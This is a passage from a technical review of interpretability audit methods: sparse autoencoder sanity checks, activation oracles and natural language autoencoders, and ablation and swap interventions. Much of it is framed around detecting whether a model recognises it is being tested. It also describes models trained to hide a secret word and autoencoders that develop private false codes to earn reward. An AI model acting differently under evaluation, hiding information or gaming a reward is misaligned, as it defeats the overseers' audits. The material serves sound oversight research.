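The best single feature from an SAE with a frozen, random decoder classified text almost as well as the best one from a trained SAE. A good probing score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. According to the paper, this happens because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Choosing the best feature also requires labels, which adds a small amount of fitting to a method that is supposed to need none.

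The frozen encoder scored 0.638 on probing, where chance is 0.5, so moderate success at probing doesn't show that an SAE learned which inputs should activate a feature. But the frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of $\tau$ with its random start $r$ has the form

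$$d = \tau r + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\,u,$$

where training can choose $u$ to be any direction perpendicular to $r$. For $\tau = 0.8$, the second coefficient is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature of the network is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so $d$ can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. The paper calculates that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starts is below $10^{-315}$. That is right for an exact match, but a similarity of 0.6 is nearly thirty times what two random directions typically have.

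The editing scores fit this reading, falling from 0.728 to 0.681 as the limit on movement tightens, and to 0.562 when the directions cannot move at all. Learning the directions therefore helps with editing, but they don't have to be exact. The near-tie with the soft-frozen dictionary shows only that we can't infer from a successful edit that a feature has been precisely located.

Causal editing also has a high floor. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and classified text at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAEs scored about 0.53 on that model and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. We can learn little from near-ties in these two settings, because none of the SAEs edited facts well. At layer 12, where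 editing did work, the fully frozen decoder beat 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did.

Across all models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the two kinds perform equally well.

Chanin's audit of these benchmarks, the closest thing to a reply, helps judge whether the small gaps are real. Chanin repeated each evaluation five times on one fixed SAE and calculated how far apart two single runs must be to exceed the noise. For sparse probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, so the headline gap of 0.03 could be noise. The gap at layer 19 was wider, at 0.813 against 0.736 for the JumpReLU design. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 is probably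 real, although *Sanity Checks* scored only 200 features per SAE in a single run.

The audit also shows that sparse probing carries some information about SAE quality. On artificial data, scores for known features that the SAE was large enough to learn had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the SAE had recovered the true directions. But the scores level off too early. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, whether its recovery was mediocre or good. Chanin could not check interpretability scores or causal editing this way because both need real language. Chanin also recommends abandoning two other common benchmarks, one of which scored a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

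A practical task can separate trained and random dictionaries more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used activations from clinical-trial protocols to study whether trials would be completed. It compared 162 SAE features with 162 random directions. The SAE features scored higher on every measure, and more than twice as high on some.

### Comparing SAEs with simpler tools

An SAE that beats a random dictionary may still not be the best tool for a job. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

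Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher would do better on test data after adding SAE probes to the existing options and choosing among them all on validation data. Choosing this way avoids favouring whichever side tried more probes, as reporting the best test score would. With plenty of balanced training data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average. They expected SAEs to help more when labels were scarce or one class was rare, but found no average improvement in either case. In direct comparisons, logistic regression was at least as good as SAE probes when some labels were wrong, and did better on shifted data.

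A feature's label can mislead. For example, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Similarly, a "test" feature could respond to English exam wording but miss a test in another form.

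Stronger baselines also removed most of an apparent gain. SAE probes that read only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the researchers gave the ordinary probes a learned way to combine tokens, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

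*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result for 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma models. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in text and whether it could steer the model to write about it. SAEs did worse than a difference of means on both tasks, and plain prompting was the best way to steer. The difference of means used 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas the SAE relied on an existing feature and an automatic description of it. The SAE's low score could therefore reflect a bad description as much as a bad feature.

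In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by replacing the automatic descriptions with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched SAE features to these tags and kept the 50 best matches among features that had a measurable effect on the output. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. With these changes, the SAE features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. This supports the view that the automatic descriptions were responsible for part of the AxBench result. But the two tests differ in how concepts were selected, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose ones for which the SAE had a good feature, while AxBench's concepts were fixed in advance. They also used labelled data, which gives up the SAE's main advantage over a difference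 of means.

### Whether two training runs find the same features

If SAE features belong to the network, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise their similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

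A feature with a convincing description did not always reappear in the other SAE. One feature, whose description scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained one with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The features were more stable than in Paulo and Belrose's study, partly because the criterion ignores the encoder and the dictionary is smaller.

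Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

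Unstable features can reflect real structure rather than noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same subspace. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many equally good ways. If "being tested" occupied such a plane, every run could find the plane while no two runs agreed on a "test" feature.

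Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable features fell sharply.

The half of GPT-2's features that reappear in almost every run must have moved a long way from their random starts. If two SAEs start from independent directions and each feature keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start, two versions of the same feature can share only the part they learned, so their similarity is at most about $0.6\times0.6 = 0.36$, well below the threshold of 0.7. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests, by contrast, that SAEs may succeed mainly by making small adjustments to random directions. It found that most feature directions were still close to their random starts after 5–10% of training, when reconstruction had already nearly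 levelled off.

That argument fails if the runs share a starting point. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, one SAE design, appeared stable only because they shared an initialisation. The developers of Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it began from the same random seed. Agreement between two Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs.

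A more stable SAE can also reconstruct activations less accurately. In the GPT-2 experiments, the original design with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%) but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar number of active features. A researcher who chose an SAE by stability alone might pick one that leaves out more of the activation.

### What an SAE offers that a probe does not

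Unlike a probe, which can find only the property that someone chose to label, an SAE can find properties that no one was looking for. Comparisons with probes and differences of means do not measure this ability, because they begin with a list of concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two datasets by examining SAE features. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. They then discovered that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text repeatedly failed to match the labels. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably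 more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. This is likely because the SAE learned the feature without the faulty labels, whereas the regression learned to reproduce some of the mistakes.

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that ordinary logistic regression, examined in the same way, would have revealed both problems. That weakens the case for SAEs, but the researchers did find the problems with the SAE first. An SAE can also separate several properties that contribute to the same label, while a regression gives only one direction per label. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for therefore has a good reason to start with an SAE and then test any findings by other means.

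The near-ties with frozen SAEs do not rule out this use. A benchmark that gives similar scores to a trained and a partly random dictionary does not distinguish them, and the trained features may still be meaningful. *Sanity Checks* itself describes its findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Checks before calling a feature the model's own

Suppose an auditor finds an SAE feature labelled "the model is being tested" and wants to cite it as something the model represents. The label alone is only a hypothesis. These checks would make it more credible:

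1. **Test the label on new kinds of text.** Use tests without exam layout, ordinary requests with it, and both in other languages. Record how often the feature is active when it shouldn't be as well as how often it is silent when it should respond.
2. **Account for the search.** If 73,728 features carried no information about tests and varied independently, each would classify about 50 of 100 balanced prompts correctly, but the best of them would get about 71. The auditor should therefore choose the feature on one set of prompts and score it on another.
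3. **Run the same search on frozen SAEs.** *Sanity Checks* recommends training all three kinds on the same data as the SAE under test, over several seeds, and reading each score separately. The auditor should compare the "test" feature with the best feature of each frozen SAE, since an average over all features says little about this one. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one GPU for Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on a random copy of the network is a further control.
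4. **Train the SAE again from independent random starts.** *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree on the match. If the feature does not reappear, check whether the new SAE can still represent its direction as a combination of a few others. If so, the auditor can report a subspace related to tests, but not a single "test" feature.
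5. **Compare it with a difference of means and a linear probe.** Give these the same labelled prompts that the auditor used to choose the feature. If they detect tests better on new data, use them as the detector and cite the SAE only as the source of the idea.

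## Testing language models trained to describe activations

Unlike an SAE, whose features still need to be interpreted, an activation verbalizer writes a description itself. Given a single activation from layer 15, it may write "the model suspects an exam." But the language model writing the description has already learned a great deal about exams and safety tests, so it could produce a plausible sentence after recovering little more from the activation than the topic of the prompt.

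### Oracles and autoencoders

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples whose answers they knew from the source text. Some asked about a system prompt ("What is the assistant's tone?"), some were yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the rest asked for the tokens just before or after the activation. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, which is the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers add the target's activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

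$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description. A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or known answers.

A researcher can ask an oracle whether the target suspects a test, but the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The autoencoder's verbalizer is given no question that hints at a test, so if it mentions one, that is better evidence of suspicion than an oracle's "yes".

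### Training an autoencoder

The training has two stages, a supervised warm start and then reinforcement learning:

1. The researchers run the target on text similar to pretraining data, take activations from one middle or late layer, and scale each to length 1.
2. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points. It lists the features a language model would use to predict what comes next.
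3. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Both begin as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.
4. Reinforcement learning then replaces Claude's summaries with the verbalizer's own descriptions. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer samples descriptions $z$, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate $R(z)$.
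5. The reconstructor takes a regression step to reduce the loss $\|h-R(z)\|^2$. The verbalizer takes a reinforcement-learning step to increase the reward $r = -\|h-R(z)\|^2$, with a penalty for drifting too far from its warm-started version.

As with SAEs, the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6–0.8 with reinforcement learning.

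The warm start keeps the descriptions readable. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE kept rising. But Claude writes the summaries from the text, without access to the activations, so the verbalizer begins by imitating another model's guesses about what the target is representing.

### Why a false description can earn a high reward

The reward depends on a description only through $R(z)$. If the reconstructor builds the same activation from two descriptions, they earn the same reward, even if one is true and the other false. Šekrst and Geld identified this gap, and several experiments measure how much it matters in practice.

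In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested an autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time in its descriptions with a false alternative. The reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction remained good when the descriptions were paraphrased but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

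Sometimes the reconstruction depends on a false claim. Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial data in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

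Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE. However, paraphrasing preserves false claims, so this test could miss a code like Dingeto's. Substituting an independent reconstructor is the better check.

A description can also score well by copying the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that received activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. An FVE of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what copying alone would achieve on the same model and layer.

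Conversely, training can fail to reward true information. For activations of length 1, the lowest expected reconstruction error that a description allows is $2-2\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations compatible with it. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise, as "horizontal" does. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

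Even a real improvement in reconstruction may not help answer an auditor's question. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations more accurately did not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

### Starting from implausible descriptions

In a more drastic experiment, researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, warm-starting one on ordinary Claude summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each claim in the resulting descriptions with the source text.

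| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with nearly the same FVE, although one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful. A likely reason is that the false summaries still quoted the snippet's final word correctly, and that word matters a lot for reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

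Reinforcement learning removed some of what Claude had added. When the researchers ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so if Claude's summaries tended to describe exam-like prompts as tests, the verbalizer might well continue to do so.

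The experiment used one small model and a small training set, and even the better autoencoder produced much less truthful descriptions than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment is still good evidence that a high FVE does not guarantee true descriptions.

### Wrong details, mostly right themes

Researchers call the invented content confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions into claims and check them against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of those that gave a detail. Most false claims were related to the text's topic. For example, the description of a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

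Lek and colleagues found more confabulation in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a judge that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of their examples shows how both can be true. The text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered three other names, but a reader would still learn that the text was giving someone's real name.

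The two groups found different effects of training. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on the Claude models, but it rose with the FVE on all three open models that Lek and colleagues trained.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text separately, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Checking for repetition helps catch random inventions, but it probably works less well against systematic mistakes. For example, a verbalizer that mistakes an exam-like layout for a model's suspicion that it is being tested could repeat the error at every token.

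These error rates cover only claims about the text, because researchers can check those. The error rate for claims about the target's internal state, such as "the model suspects an exam," is unknown and could be higher or lower.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to correct the descriptions by rewarding true claims. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, but adding it only for the final 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. In both cases, the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it had no way to verify them.

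### The input-only baseline

An auditor normally has the prompt as well as the activations, so a description that only restates what can be inferred from the prompt is no use as evidence about the network, even if it is accurate. The input-only baseline measures how well a language model can answer the same question from the prompt alone, without any activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline on a standard test for verbalizers. Each prompt mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer must give a related fact, such as the currency. They compared a verbalizer trained on question-and-answer pairs with an untrained Patchscope and used the same language model as target, verbalizer and baseline.

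| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer, with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscope, with one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, with the text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer did no better on average than a model that only read the prompt. Li and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer could be doing much the same thing. They trained a separate model to recover the prompt from Llama's activations and gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64. The verbalizer's score is therefore what we would expect if it recovered the prompt and answered from its own general knowledge.

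### Facts that only the target knows

A fairer test needs answers that are stored in the target model but not in the prompt or the verbalizer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, then gave them prompts about those people. The verbalizer, which was not trained on the biographies, had to report facts such as a person's country or favourite food.

In the first version, the facts matched the names, so a person's name was a clue to their country. The trained verbalizer got 72% of the countries right, but the input-only baseline got 36% using the same clues. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When they used invented people with invented attributes, the verbalizer scored zero on all six kinds of fact.

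They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer and not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should not report facts the target never learned, but this one's answers matched the invented facts 27% of the time on average. Some of these matches were probably chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the rate was about the same (24%) when the target had been taught the facts too.

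The zero is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the invented facts may be hard for any method to read from the target's activations. A linear probe trained on those activations averaged only 25% on the same facts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also argue that more varied training helps. On their own version of the shuffled test, accuracy on open models rose from about 5% for an untrained model to 14% for the full oracle, and accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

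Their best evidence comes from 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from prompts that did not contain it, while the best earlier interpretability method did so 4% of the time. A baseline that saw only these prompts could name the word only by luck. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the secret word for most such models by describing the difference between their activations and those of the original model.

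Verbalizers can report information that is not in the prompt, but these successes come from narrowly fine-tuned models. Minder and colleagues found that such fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces. The oracle study reduced this problem by mixing 90% ordinary chat into the fine-tuning data of the secret-word models.

The baseline also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 read only the document and was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. An auditor should use the target as the baseline reader to test whether the target has information that it fails to report, and the strongest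 model available to test whether the verbalizer adds anything to the audit.

### Predicting what a model will do

The baseline can also test explanations of behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it did so in one of 30.

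They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, an autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. On Gemma, the researchers also varied the number of tool calls and token positions. Adding a tool to the transcript changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings.

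The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, they explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A description that mentions both suspicion of a test and refusal, for example, does not establish that the model refused because it suspected a test.

Verbalizers may still suggest causes worth testing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend them for that. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also tested this use by giving two older Claude models only descriptions of four behaviours whose causes the autoencoder had helped to find. The known cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples for every behaviour. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor should ask an ordinary model for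 hypotheses before crediting the verbalizer with a discovery.

### Steering with an edited description

An autoencoder allows one test that an oracle does not, because its reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference $\Delta$ to the original activation:

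$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. But the researchers put the success rate at only about 50%, and some completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6.

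The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might only have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than adding a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

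These results show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that influence the model. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because the reconstructor will also produce a vector from a false description. A useful control would make the same edit in a description written from the prompt alone. If that steers the model equally well, the verbalizer's reading of the activation adds nothing to the steering.

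### Uses that survive these tests

Verbalizers are most useful for finding content that is absent from the prompt, as with the secret words. An auditor can scan descriptions of many activations for a recurring theme that nothing in the text explains, then test it by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also advises reading for themes rather than single claims and seeking independent corroboration. An auditor using an oracle can ask the same question several times and keep only answers that agree, a filter that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses. That paper also cites tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

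Comparing descriptions across two sets of prompts is safer than interpreting a single description. If the descriptions mention tests more often on one set, the difference may be informative even when the individual rates are not calibrated. Anthropic has used autoencoders this way in audits. The two sets still need matching layouts and topics, and a reader that sees only the inputs should judge both.

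For evaluation awareness, a stricter comparison would use two fine-tuned copies of a model, only one of which has learned from its training documents that a particular harmless phrase marks a test. Both copies would read the same prompt containing the phrase. A method that sees only the prompt could not tell the copies apart, so a verbalizer that mentioned a test only for the copy that had learned this would be reporting something about the copy itself. The verbalizer must not have been trained on those documents, or it could mention a test because of its own training.

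A single sentence such as "the model suspects an exam" should not count as evidence of a suspicion without such support, however high the FVE. If the description doesn't mention a suspicion, the model may still have one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to mention particular concepts even when the activation contains them. Training an autoencoder can also remove useful information from its descriptions. After the first 100 steps in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about methods for solving mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Anyone choosing when to stop training should therefore track both the FVE and performance on tasks with known answers that resemble the audit question.

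## Testing a finding by intervention when the intervention is also trained

A probe can correctly detect "this prompt is a test" at layer 15 even if no later layer uses that information. The same is true of an SAE feature or a verbalizer's description. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

Two interventions are common. Both start from a direction $w$ of length 1, such as the one a probe found. Ablation removes the activation's component along $w$:

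$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w.$$

A swap needs two prompts, a base and a source. It gives the base activation the source's score along $w$:

$$h'_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} + (h_{\text{source}}\cdot w - h_{\text{base}}\cdot w)\,w.$$

If the model uses $w$ to recognise tests, swapping in the score from a test should make it treat an ordinary request as a test. The swaps along Jacobian-lens directions and the causal editing with SAEs follow the same idea. Every possible result can mislead:

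| Result | Tempting conclusion | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation changes the output | The model needs the information | The ablation damaged something else that lies along $w$ |
| Ablation changes nothing | The model does not use the information | The activation contains a second copy, or a normally idle component takes over |
| A swap changes the output as predicted | The model normally uses $w$ | The swap opened a pathway that is idle in normal runs |
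| A swap changes nothing | The model does not use the information | The layer or position is wrong, or $w$ is only part of the representation |

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Suppose an activation stores a label $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If the later layers read only the first coordinate, the model's performance collapses even though the activation still contains $y$. If they read only the second, performance doesn't change even though the model depends entirely on $y$.

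In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang argues that removing one direction cannot test whether a model needs the information a probe reads along it. Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs on three tasks: tracking whether a running count is odd or even (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang did four training runs for each combination of task and design. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For one transformer on the bracket task, both probes scored 1.000.

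The effect on the networks' own performance varied. On brackets, removing one direction cost close to a third of the task accuracy. On the other two tasks, Jiang reports losses of at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the networks did not use what the probe had read. (An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, so the contrast between tasks may be smaller.)

Jiang then used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance or the method reaches a limit of 100 directions. Removing that many directions from networks with a width of 128 could do damage by itself, so Jiang also removed random subspaces of the same size as a control. In the table, a loss of 1 means the network fell to chance on its task.

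| Task and network | Accuracy of a new probe afterwards (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.517 (0.50) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.512 (0.50) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.859 (0.50) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 0.184 (0.17) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations, transformer | 0.194 (0.17) | 0.968 | 0.039 |

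The two Mamba-2 rows are good evidence that those networks needed the information in a linearly readable form. The LSTM row is weaker evidence because a new probe could still read the answer 86% of the time, and Jiang argues that a large loss does not show necessity while the information survives. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit before the probes fell to chance. In one Mamba run on parity, by contrast, no linear probe could read the answer after 23 directions were removed, yet the network still solved the task, perhaps by using a non-linear copy.

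When two pretrained models were fine-tuned on parity, removing up to 256 directions lowered performance by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Even with that many directions, the erasure was usually incomplete, since the procedure reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs across parity and brackets.

Jiang concludes that a single-direction ablation supports no claim about necessity, whether the loss is large or small. That is right, but a large loss can still support a narrower claim. Random directions carrying about as much variance as the probe's cost almost nothing, so a large loss shows that the network's normal computation depends on that particular direction. For an auditor, this may be enough. A small loss is much less informative, and the auditor should check two things before interpreting it:

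- **Does a refitted probe still work?** If so, the ablation did not remove the information.
- **Does the direction vary more than a random one?** In the fine-tuned Mamba, the parity probe's direction did not, so removing it changed almost nothing.

The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but ablation did the most damage at layer 7. An auditor who ablates only the layer where the probe is most accurate could miss the layer where the model is most sensitive to ablation.

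### Training the swap itself

A probe's direction might be the wrong one to swap, because training a probe rewards reading a label and not changing the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the intervention directly:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm for the task, with named intermediate variables.
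2. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets.
3. For a base and a source input, DAS rotates both activations with a matrix $R$, copies one variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back. The network then finishes its run.
4. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, which gives the output the network should produce. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to bring the network's output closer to it. The network's weights stay fixed.
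5. With $R$ trained, the researcher counts how often the network and the algorithm agree after a swap. This score is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A small network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. To give its inputs a meaning, let $x_1=1$ if a prompt looks like a test and $x_2=1$ if the request is harmful. The network refuses only if both are 1. It computes

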